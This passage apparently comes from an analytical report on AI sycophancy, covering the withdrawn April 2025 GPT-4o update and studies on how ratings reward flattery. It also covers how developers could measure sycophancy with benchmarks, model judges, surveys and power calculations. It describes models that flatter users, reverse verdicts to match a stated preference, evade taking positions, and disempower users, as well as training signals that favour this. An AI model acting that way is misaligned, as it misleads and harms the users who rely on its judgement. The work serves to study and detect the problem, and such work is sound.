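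The case for a longer test is a little stronger. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Some users might have tired of the flattery after a few weeks. But the version HH replaced had been in general use for four weeks, and Altman thought it was too sycophantic as well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the updates of early 2025 increased usage. This is weak evidence because ChatGPT was also growing for other reasons, but it gives no sign that another month of testing would have made HH look worse on the same metrics.

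The last of the four options, a formal right for expert testers to block a launch, is the most likely to have worked, because the experts had noticed something wrong without a new metric. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that they should have a veto, and that if they collectively say a model feels off, the people who want to launch should have to find out why and convince them. We can still only infer that the testers would have used a veto in April. OpenAI describes their concerns mildly, and "slightly off" may not have seemed a good enough reason to stop months of work.

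A veto could also block a launch that would have succeeded. In a podcast that OpenAI (2025) released that July, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, asked ChatGPT ten hard questions the night before its 2022 launch and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. An expert with a veto might have stopped that launch, which proved highly successful.

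Mowshowitz's version partly avoids this problem, because it resembles Airbnb's review more than an absolute veto. The experts' doubts would start an investigation, and the launch could go ahead once somebody had answered them. In this case the investigation could have been quick. If the experts suspected that HH gave unwarranted praise in 30% of suitable conversations, compared with 15% for the version in use, about 125 judged answers from each version would be enough to detect that difference with 80% power, by the formula from the checkout test. OpenAI was already working on sycophancy evaluations, and Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

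### Whether a quick rollback is enough

The episode can be seen as a success. On the podcast, Chen argued that there is no substitute for feedback from real use, and that it is fine for a company to have to revert something. Turley said that being able to revert an update lowers the stakes of releasing it. Chen added that only a small fraction of power users had flagged the sycophancy and that OpenAI had responded early. On this view, extra checks would spare users a few days of an occasional bad update, but would delay every good one.

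This argument is reasonable for a product whose faults are obvious and do little lasting harm, but weaker for a chatbot that 500 million people used each week, some of them for advice about health or relationships. OpenAI could also have limited the damage without giving up feedback from real use. It rolled the update out to all users in about a day, whereas LinkedIn normally keeps a change at half of its users for at least a week. If OpenAI had kept HH at 5% of users over the weekend, about 25 million weekly users would have had it, which was probably enough for the same complaints to appear.

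Chen's observation that most people noticed nothing is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the rollback depended on a few users who recognized crude flattery and complained about it in public. Subtler flattery might have drawn no complaints, and the ability to roll back quickly would not have helped. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good, so it evidently doesn't consider rollback sufficient by itself.

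The version that OpenAI restored may also have been sycophantic. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but Altman had already complained on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" were too sycophantic, as Fortune reported. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the restored version, which employees called GG, and OpenAI did not want to go back any further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. The problem may have been older still, since SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Reddit users were complaining of a "praise bias" at the start of the year.

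Nobody has published a measurement of how sycophantic GG was, so the only evidence that it was sycophantic is Altman's remark and users' impressions. If he was right, the rollback removed the worst of the sycophancy, but hundreds of millions of people were still using a sycophantic model.

A flawed baseline also weakens the tests of later versions. Suppose GG gave unwarranted praise in 15% of suitable conversations, and OpenAI adopted a guardrail with a margin of one percentage point. A successor at 15.5% could pass, even if 15% was already far too much. The developer therefore needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison with the version in use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, found that in ChatGPT's own interface GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. GPT-5 would easily pass a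 test against GPT-4o and could still fail any reasonable absolute limit.

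## Why users' own signals can favour sycophancy

Users in OpenAI's test of the April update preferred it and came back to it more often. This was a single test, and nobody outside OpenAI has seen the data, so the result could be a fluke. Since then, researchers have run controlled experiments on how people rate a sycophantic chatbot and how it affects their judgement. Their results bear on two assumptions behind the analogy with A/B testing, namely that we know which direction of change in a metric is good and that the metric will move within the test period.

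### When a quick measure can replace a slow outcome

A surrogate is a quickly measured outcome that a company uses in place of a slower one that matters more. A thumbs-up, for example, might stand in for whether a chatbot's advice did somebody any good. The developer can rely on it if it has directionality, so that a change which improves the quick measure also improves the slow outcome. With ΔS for a change's effect on the quick measure and ΔY for its effect on the slow outcome, the condition is:

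if ΔS > 0, then ΔY > 0

This condition is about the effects of changes, so a correlation between users can't establish it, as with the crashes in Office 365. It also has to hold for the kind of change the developer is about to make. As a deliberately simple model, suppose users reward accuracy and agreement equally, but unwarranted agreement harms them:

ΔS = Δa + Δg

ΔY = Δa − Δg

Here Δa is the change in accuracy and Δg is the change in unwarranted agreement. An update that raises accuracy by 2 points and doesn't change unwarranted agreement improves both the ratings and the outcome by 2. An update that raises unwarranted agreement by 3 points and lowers accuracy by 1 also improves the ratings by 2, but it worsens the outcome by 4. A live test would show the same gain in ratings for both updates.

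Checking the ratings against past updates might not reveal the problem. If those updates had mostly changed accuracy, the ratings and the outcome would have moved together, and the ratings would look like an excellent surrogate until an update changed how much the model agrees with users. Training on ratings makes such an update more likely, because agreeing more is one way to increase the reward.

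The simple model assumes that people reward unwarranted agreement and that it harms them. Both assumptions need evidence.

### Ratings and judgement after one conversation

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models affirm what users have done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of these cases.

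They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States, and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they randomly assigned each participant to one of two versions of the chatbot. Both versions used GPT-4o, but one was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

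Participants who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. But they were also more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged their side to be wrong, and each read a single answer. The effects on judgement were larger. In one experiment, participants who read a sycophantic answer felt 62% more in the right than those who read a critical one, and in the other they felt 43% more in the right. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read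 a sycophantic one.

So the measures that resemble a chat product's metrics improved while people's judgement got worse. Ratings can also change for unrelated reasons. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written an answer and told others that an AI had written the same answer. Participants rated the answer higher when told a person had written it, but the label made no significant difference to how they judged the conflict.

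One reason to be careful with these results is that Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return but did not observe whether they did.

The researchers compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that disapproved of the user. The sycophantic chatbot's higher ratings may partly reflect people's dislike of being told they have behaved unacceptably, and a developer is unlikely to release a model that always sides against the user. The researchers had considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral answers as approval.

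The real conflicts were ambiguous, and the critical chatbot had instructions to find everybody in the wrong, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm because outsiders had judged the user to be at fault, though participants' personal stake in the live conversations makes those more informative about ratings.

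### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one and followed people for longer. Its five preregistered studies had 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone and format. The sycophantic one also had instructions to support the user's views. For the neutral one, the researchers added a second step that removed any validating language from each answer.

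In the first study, 228 people described a personal problem. They wanted understanding and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical information equally from both. In the second, another 391 people discussed a problem with one of the chatbots. They rated the sycophantic one higher for understanding, reassurance and certainty, but not for information. In the third, 592 people had the same kind of conversation and then thought about raising the problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

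The fourth study was a three-week trial with 1,364 people, chosen to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had four conversations a week on topics where uncritical support could do real damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The table compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one. The last column is a judgement about what a developer could see in its own data.

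| Measure | Sycophantic compared with neutral | Would a developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the conversations | Higher | Probably, as better ratings |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | Higher, and rising faster | Probably, as better ratings |
| Preference for close people over the chatbot as a source of advice | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 | Perhaps, as more return visits |
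| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | No |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | No |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | No |

The measures a developer would probably see all favour the sycophantic chatbot. The only measure that clearly got worse was satisfaction with other people, which a chat product doesn't record.

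The difference in satisfaction is small, with the two averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart (d = 0.20). If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Satisfaction was also an exploratory outcome rather than one of the trial's four main ones, so the result needs confirmation in another trial. The figure compares two chatbots, so it doesn't show whether the sycophantic one lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

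The researchers also instructed their chatbots to take a fixed attitude in every conversation and chose topics where the difference would matter. An ordinary model update changes behaviour less, and most people also use chatbots for other things. A real update would probably have an even smaller effect on the average user, though a very small effect on hundreds of millions of people could matter.

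Ibrahim and colleagues offer an explanation for the fall. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and the researchers used a statistical analysis to attribute 41% of the difference in satisfaction to this smaller gap. They did not assign the gap at random, so the analysis can't prove that it caused the difference. But if it did, the harm comes from something users like, and a developer who used ratings to make the chatbot more understanding would also increase the harm.

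A further experiment with 1,099 people limits what one can conclude from Cheng and colleagues' work. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. The earlier experiments measured different outcomes, so this result doesn't contradict them. But it suggests that part of the earlier effect came from the critical chatbot, which may have made people more willing to apologise.

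### Preferences and return visits

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice.

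This is close to the side-by-side comparisons that OpenAI uses, which suggests that those comparisons are a poor check on sycophancy. Still, 45.4% of participants preferred one of the other chatbots. A developer that gave everyone the sycophantic version because it won the comparison would overrule nearly half of its users, many of whom wanted a less agreeable one.

The trial can't show whether a sycophantic chatbot brings people back, because the researchers scheduled the conversations and paid a bonus for completing all 12. The evidence suggesting that it does comes from what people told Cheng's group they would do, the shift towards the chatbot as a source of advice in the three-week trial, and what OpenAI employees told the *New York Times* about the April update. Nobody has published a comparison of real visits to more and less sycophantic versions of the same model. If sycophancy does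 bring people back, chatbots lack a safeguard that Bing had, because sessions per user could expose the harm from Bing's bug, while return visits to a sycophantic chatbot may rise along with its ratings.

The length of the test makes this problem worse. A seven-day live test, the length Meta uses, would have covered only four of the trial's 12 conversations. It would still have recorded the favourable ratings, because participants felt better understood by the sycophantic chatbot from the start. A longer test would have made that chatbot look even better on this measure, which kept rising for three weeks. The assumption that a metric will move within the test period holds for the ratings but may not hold for the harm. Measuring a slower harm would take a longer study that asks about life outside the chatbot.

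### Ratings in real Claude conversations

Participants in experiments know that somebody is studying them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked instead at how people used Anthropic's Claude in ordinary life. They used an automatic, privacy-preserving tool to classify 1.5 million conversations by whether the conversation could "disempower" the user in one of three ways:

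- It could distort the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming that strangers are following them.
- It could replace the user's own value judgements, for example by declaring a partner toxic.
- It could lead the user to act against their own values, for example by sending a breakup message that the model wrote.

These categories overlap only partly with sycophancy. Sycophantic validation was the most common way the conversations risked distorting reality, but a ready-made breakup message may involve no flattery. Anthropic estimates that severe cases made up between about 0.01% and 0.1% of conversations, with the rate varying by domain.

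Sharma and colleagues also classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than conversations about code.

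The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. The share of thumbs-up was still above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted or made a value judgement in a way that seemed to conflict with their own values. In about 50 of the conversations examined, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most users who had come to believe in a conspiracy kept believing in it, and some thanked Claude.

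This difference is partly a product of the method. The classifier could identify a regretted action because the user expressed regret, and users who express regret are less likely to give a thumbs-up. It could identify an adopted belief from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which satisfied users make. It is safer to conclude that a rating can reflect a harm only if the user discovers it before rating the conversation. A user may find out within an hour that sending a message was a mistake, but may never find out that a belief is false.

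The comparison has other weaknesses. The rated conversations may not be typical. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked the practical help and not the flattery. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a less agreeable answer. The study therefore shows that ratings don't flag these conversations, but not that users liked the harmful part.

Severe cases are also too rare to affect an average much. Suppose 1 in 1,000 rated conversations is severe. If users gave every one of these a thumbs-down, the share of thumbs-up would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. A developer that looks only at the average would therefore miss the problem even if users recognised every severe case.

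Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that developers train to predict which answers people prefer and then use as a reward in training. They wrote 360 prompts that invite disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. The preference model then picked the best answer from increasingly large sets of these answers. A larger set gives the model more to choose from, so if it favoured disempowering answers, it would have picked them more often as the sets grew.

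The share of harmful answers hardly changed. The developer had trained this preference model to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may explain why it favoured such answers less than raw thumbs ratings did, but it didn't discourage them either. This is weak evidence about real training, because the prompts were artificial and the program that graded the answers was inconsistent. It does suggest that combining user approval with other goals can remove the incentive to give harmful answers without creating any incentive to avoid them.

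### What users notice and what they miss

If everybody liked sycophancy, nobody would have complained about the April update. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied such complaints in 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum, written in the second half of 2025. They found that users have several ways of catching a sycophantic answer:

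- They notice stock praise, especially when an answer opens by calling an ordinary question brilliant.
- They test the model on something they know well. One user proposed bad business ideas for a startup, and ChatGPT supported them all.
- They ask the same question in a different way and find that the answer has reversed.
- They compare the answer with a book, a search engine or another chatbot.

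Many of these users were annoyed, and some moved to a competitor. Their ratings and return visits would correctly count against sycophancy. Noshin and colleagues also cite experiments in which sycophancy reduced trust when the chatbot was very friendly, because people found it insincere. There is a hint of this in the experiments by Cheng's group, where sycophancy raised people's belief in the model's integrity less when the answer was warm and human-like than when it was plain. A developer that makes its model both warmer and more flattering may therefore lose approval, as OpenAI did in public.

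Users' approval can also be deserved. Noshin and colleagues used a word list to estimate sentiment and found positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour in 9.96% of the discussions and negative feelings in 9.46%. Some users said that ChatGPT's support had helped them get through a mental health crisis or recognize abuse. If they are right, both the short-term measure and the long-term outcome improved. Some of this support may also have been warranted, in which case it was not sycophancy.

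These figures don't show how many users notice sycophancy, because the researchers found the posts by searching for words related to flattery and so mostly heard from people who had noticed something. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the study for the claim that users are unlikely to notice, but the sample can't support that either. Users may also be wrong about what they notice. One remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable, although the update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy came out in April.

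Users who notice sycophancy don't always rate it badly. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people enjoyed a computer's flattery and rated the computer more favourably even when they knew the flattery was insincere. Some Reddit users said they skipped the compliments, and others wrote instructions telling ChatGPT to be more critical. If users who wrote such instructions then like the answers, their thumbs-up will count in favour of a model whose normal behaviour they had rejected, unless the developer analyses their ratings separately.

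Users can catch sycophancy by comparing the answer with something else, such as their own knowledge or a second answer. This is hardest when they ask about their own conduct, because the model gets only the user's side, which the user already believes. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic answers mentioned the other person less often, and users are unlikely to notice that a perspective is missing if they hadn't considered it themselves. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", and according to the preprint, they did so about as often as people who had talked to the critical one.

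A model that changes its opinion to suit the user is similarly hard to catch. Jiang and colleagues asked 17 models whether various everyday choices were good or bad, putting each question to each model 30 times. They kept the questions on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. Then they asked again in a new conversation, with the user stating the opposite preference but giving no argument. Depending on the model, the verdict changed to match the user's preference in 5% to 56% of cases. The more capable models changed their verdicts less often.

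The researchers then trained programs to recognize the changed verdicts from the answer alone. Given one changed and one unchanged answer, the best program would pick the changed one about 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The task was harder than in real life because the researchers had forbidden the models to mention the user's preference. A real user also knows what preference they stated, but they still can't tell whether the model changed its verdict to match it or would have given the same answer anyway. To find out, they would have to ask again without stating a preference, and a user who is happy with the answer has little reason to do that.

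## Turning sycophancy into a guardrail metric

To set a guardrail on sycophancy, a developer first has to decide what to count and find a way to count it without relying on users' approval.

### What to count

Even experts disagree about which answers are sycophantic. *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026) cites a survey by Ye and colleagues in which 94.3% of experts called AI sycophancy a problem. But when experts rated individual cases, differences between the cases accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in ratings (an intraclass correlation of 0.184). The rest came from differences between the experts and from noise.

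Part of the disagreement is about what "sycophancy" covers. Ibrahim and colleagues note that some studies count agreement with false claims, others endorsement of a user's actions in a personal conflict, and others failure to challenge the user's framing of the situation. A reply can fail any one of these tests and pass the others. Suppose a man took his sister's car without asking, wrongly believes that her insurance covers anyone who drives it, and asks a chatbot how to stop her overreacting.

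| Reply | Agrees with the false claim | Endorses his conduct | Accepts his framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're right about the insurance, but you should have asked, and her anger is reasonable." | Yes | No | No |
| "The policy doesn't cover you, so I see why she's angry. Still, you were right to take the car." | No | Yes | No |
| "The policy doesn't cover you. To calm her down, pick a quiet moment and let her talk." | No | No | Yes |

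The choice of benchmark can reverse a comparison between models. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) points to two benchmarks that ranked the same models in opposite orders. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which mostly counts explicit agreement with users' factual claims, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark from Cheng's group that measures how much a model protects the user's self-image. A developer that chose its benchmark after seeing both results could pass almost any limit.

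The tests also use different standards. For factual questions, the standard is the correct answer, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures how often a model abandons it for a wrong one when a user pushes back. Questions about conduct have no answer key, so ELEPHANT compares models with people. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), 11 models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than humans did.

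*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own opinion as the standard, because a model that disagrees with people may simply have different moral views. The researchers show the model the same story twice, once as a stranger's and once as the user's, and count how often the verdict changes. The test by Jiang and colleagues, in which a model reverses its verdict to suit a stated preference, follows the same logic. So does a part of ELEPHANT that presents a conflict from each side in turn, where the models sided with whoever was asking in 48% of cases.

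A guardrail that compares a model with itself is attractive because nobody has to settle who was right, but a model that excuses everybody would pass it. In Li's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found fault with 94% of the strangers and Qwen 2.5 with only 58%, so Qwen had far fewer criticisms to withhold from users. A developer also needs some cases where the facts are known or the user is plainly at fault. The three replies about the car fail in different ways, so the developer should report each kind of failure separately, as an average could hide a rise in one of them.

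The metric also needs to record how serious each failure is. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* proposes classifying sycophantic answers by severity, as well as by what the model agrees with and how it agrees. Without a severity rating, praise for a bad poem would count as much as praise for stopping medication.

### Testing with stored prompts

Running stored prompts is the cheapest way to measure sycophancy, and a developer can do it before any user sees the new model. The results depend heavily on what the prompts contain.

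Li and colleagues took 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts and 400 with unpopular opinions. They asked seven models to comment on each post as a stranger's, using five different wordings and taking the majority verdict. Then they sent the post alone, as if the user had written it. In one post, a juror had recognized the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the jury to convict him. One model called this highly unethical and possibly illegal when judging it as a stranger's story, but when the post appeared to be the user's own, it said that disclosing the connection "might have been beneficial".

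Across the conflict posts, Claude withheld 27.7% of its critical verdicts when it addressed the user, and Llama 3.3 withheld 46.3%. The opposite change was much rarer. These figures probably overstate the sycophancy, because the models were asked for an assessment only when the post came from a stranger. Some models may have left out the verdict because they weren't asked for one, and the study counted any answer that didn't imply fault as favourable.

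The study's second comparison avoids this problem, because the model addresses the user in both cases and only the user's mood differs. When the system prompt described the user as lonely, the models withheld critical verdicts an average of 12.9 percentage points more often. The increase was 10.3 points for distress and 7.8 for joy. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most sensitive, with increases of 17 to 25 points depending on the mood. A test set without emotional context would therefore miss some of the sycophancy toward the users who may be most vulnerable to it.

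On the opinion posts, the models more often avoided taking a position than switched to agreement. With a distressed user, GPT-4o was 57.9 points more likely to replace disagreement with no position. Li and colleagues call this evasive sycophancy. A guardrail that counted only agreement would miss these answers, so the scoring needs a separate category for evasion.

A model's response can also depend on how it learns the user's mood. Claude's behavior changed little when the system prompt described the mood, but when users said they were distressed, the share of critical verdicts it withheld rose by 16 percentage points. Developers should test both cases, since a chat product can pick up a user's mood from stored memories or from the conversation.

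Sycophancy also varies by subject. Jiang and colleagues tested models on 600 everyday topics and collected 290,460 answers. The models reversed their verdict to suit the user in 39% of cases about education and 32% about relationships, but 13% about health and 7% about the environment. A developer could lower its overall sycophancy score by adding more questions about the environment, so the mix of subjects has to stay fixed.

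### Whether the test predicts the product

Researchers usually send prompts through an application programming interface (API), which lets software use a model. Most people use a chat website, where the developer may add its own instructions, memory and safety features. To test whether this difference affects sycophancy, Klem and Peters sent the same 1,000 conflict posts and 1,000 two-sided conflicts to four models through both routes and collected 57,000 answers. The table gives the share of sycophantic answers, averaged over ELEPHANT's four measures.

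| Model | API | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Claude had the lowest rate through the API but the third lowest on the website. Individual measures differed even more. ChatGPT accepted the user's framing 29.9 percentage points more often on its website than through the API, and DeepSeek sided with both parties to a conflict in 82.3% of cases through the API and 43.0% on the website.

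The study can't identify the cause, because outsiders don't know what each company adds to its website. The levels are also inexact. ELEPHANT counts some softened criticism as sycophancy when it may just be tact, and when the researchers sent the same post to a website three times, all three scores agreed in only 75.8% of cases.

For a launch decision, the developer needs to know whether a change in the offline score predicts a change in the product. Klem and Peters tested only one version of each model, so their results don't show whether it does. If the website's score were always 18 points higher than the API's, the API would still be a good guide to whether an update had made things worse. But the gap ranged from −39 to +31 points across models and measures, so assuming that it stays the same after an update would be risky. The developer can avoid the problem by running its stored prompts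 through the complete product, including the system prompt and the memory feature.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) allows a rough check on how well offline scores predict changes in live use. It reports how much an update to GPT-5 reduced the share of answers that fell short of OpenAI's standards, both in difficult test conversations and, by estimate, in live traffic. For psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share fell by 89% in the test conversations (from 73% to 8%) and by an estimated 65% in live traffic. For emotional reliance on the chatbot, the reductions were 94% offline and about 80% live, and for suicide and self-harm they were 61% and 65%.

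So the offline tests correctly predicted the direction of all three changes, but not the size. This is encouraging for a guardrail that only has to detect a worsening. However, all three changes were large improvements that OpenAI made on purpose. A small, accidental worsening would be harder to predict offline.

### Judging live conversations

A developer can also sample real conversations and have a second model judge them. Anthropic did this in its study of personal guidance, which started with a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. According to the passage Willison (2026) quotes, the sycophancy judge looked at whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 showed half as much sycophancy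 in relationship guidance as Opus 4.6, after training aimed at this problem.

The judge's mistakes can hide a real change. Suppose 9% of conversations are sycophantic, and the judge catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. The measured rate will be 11.75%. If an update doubles the true rate to 18%, the measured rate will be 18.5%. The measured rise is only 6.75 points, compared with a true rise of 9, so the update would pass a guardrail with a 7-point margin.

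Real judges can be much worse than this. Jiang and colleagues asked two small language models whether answers were sycophantic, showing them one answer at a time. The models scored 59% and 54% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Detectors trained for the task did better, but the best scored 88% on answers from Mistral's models and only 60 to 65% on those from Gemini and GPT. All the detectors did worse on answers from models that weren't in their training data. A developer would have the same problem at every launch, because the detector wouldn't have been trained on answers from the new version.

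Judges do much better at recognizing what position an answer takes. Li and colleagues had three experts label 140 answers, and GPT-4.1's labels agreed with the experts' majority about as well as the experts agreed with each other. So it is probably better to ask the judge only whether an answer criticizes the user, and to detect sycophancy by comparing two answers. The developer could sample questions from live conversations, remove the user's stated preference and ask the model again. This takes more work and requires careful handling of private conversations, but it makes the judge's task easier.

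### Asking users

Stored prompts and judged conversations don't show what happens to people afterwards. Ibrahim's group found lower satisfaction with other people in their three-week trial only because they asked participants about it. A developer could put similar questions to users in both arms of an A/B test.

A user survey would need carefully chosen questions. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* offers a questionnaire, based on research papers, blog posts and dictionary definitions, that is useful for people who read somebody else's conversation. Users who rate their own conversations can report only the flattery they noticed, and many participants in Cheng's experiments called the sycophantic chatbot objective. Users can answer questions about sleep, friendships or decisions they now regret without having noticed any flattery.

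Only a minority of users will answer the survey. If 2% respond, getting 39,000 answers in each group requires sending it to nearly 2 million people per group. The two groups of respondents will also not be comparable if the new model changes who responds, for example because people who have grown attached to it are more willing to fill in the survey.

### How many users it takes

A margin is useless if the test can't detect a loss of that size. For an average such as a satisfaction score, the formula from the checkout test becomes

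n = 15.7 / d²

Here n is the number of users per group and d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. (The exact factor is 15.7. The earlier formula rounds it up to 16.) For something that either happens or doesn't, the formula for a rise from p₁ to p₂ is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Ibrahim's group found a difference in satisfaction of d = 0.2 in their trial. An ordinary update might have a tenth of that effect, and detecting it would take a hundred times as many users.

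Changes in rare events are even harder to detect. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The table shows how many users each group needs for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% significance level.

| Change to detect | Users per group |
|---|---|
| Survey score, d = 0.2 | About 390 |
| Survey score, d = 0.02 | About 39,000 |
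| Possible psychosis or mania doubles from 0.07% to 0.14% | About 34,000 |
| Possible psychosis or mania rises by a tenth, to 0.077% | About 2.4 million |

Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* reports a later estimate from Sharma's group, which studied 1.5 million Claude conversations and found distortion of reality in 1 in 1,300, or 0.077%. That is close to OpenAI's figure, but it counts conversations instead of users and includes false beliefs unrelated to illness. Either figure would require samples of about the same size.

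The smaller rise is the more realistic danger. Many of the people in the 0.07% would presumably have shown these signs whichever model they used, so an update would have to be extraordinarily harmful to double the rate. But even a rise of a tenth would add about 63,000 people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, and 0.07% of 900 million is 630,000.

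OpenAI could detect such a rise with about 0.5% of its users. A company with a million weekly users could not reliably detect it in a one-week test, even with half of its users in each group, because the rise would have to be about 22% or larger.

These figures also assume that the developer can identify the affected users without error, which it can't. OpenAI says it has to accept false alarms to find a useful share of rare cases, as with a medical test for a rare disease. Suppose its detector finds 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other users. Nearly two thirds of the flagged users will be false alarms, and detecting a doubling will take about 92,000 users per group instead of 34,000.

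A developer can avoid much of this problem by writing a thousand difficult test conversations instead of waiting for rare ones to occur. On OpenAI's test of mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 92% of cases. Detecting a fall to 88% would take about 880 conversations per version, or fewer if both versions answer the same prompts. However, the test measures how the model answers people in distress, not whether it causes distress.

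The clinicians who graded such answers for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Grading more answers will not remove this uncertainty. If the clinicians disagree because they have different views of what a good answer is, the developer has to choose between those views before it can say whether an update made answers worse.

### What to compare with

A non-inferiority test usually compares the new version with the current one, so the small losses it permits can add up over many launches. Suppose 9% of the current model's answers are sycophantic and the margin is one percentage point. Ten updates that each add half a point can all pass if the tests are large enough, raising the rate to 14%.

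If the changes were random, they would partly cancel out. Ten changes of half a point, each equally likely to go up or down, would typically move the rate by only about 1.6 points. But a developer that uses users' approval to train and select versions has reason to expect more increases than decreases.

With a fixed reference, the developer compares every update with the same old model. The second update would bring the total rise to a full point, so it would almost certainly fail a large non-inferiority test. An absolute limit, say 10%, would have a similar effect and would also help if the old model was already too sycophantic, as the version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 may have been. However, a fixed reference lets later models keep the old model's faults, and an absolute limit works only if a score of 10% represents the same level of sycophancy every year.

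Human graders' standards change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Voters can prefer one answer, call a tie or say both are bad. The study includes only models whose versions never changed, and follows the votes on each pair of models from May 2023 to August 2024.

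The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that people had judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. Chen and colleagues checked whether people had started asking harder questions, but the rise was nearly the same after they accounted for the prompts' content and difficulty. It also appeared when they followed individual voters, identified by network address. The most likely explanation is that people had become used to better models and expected more.

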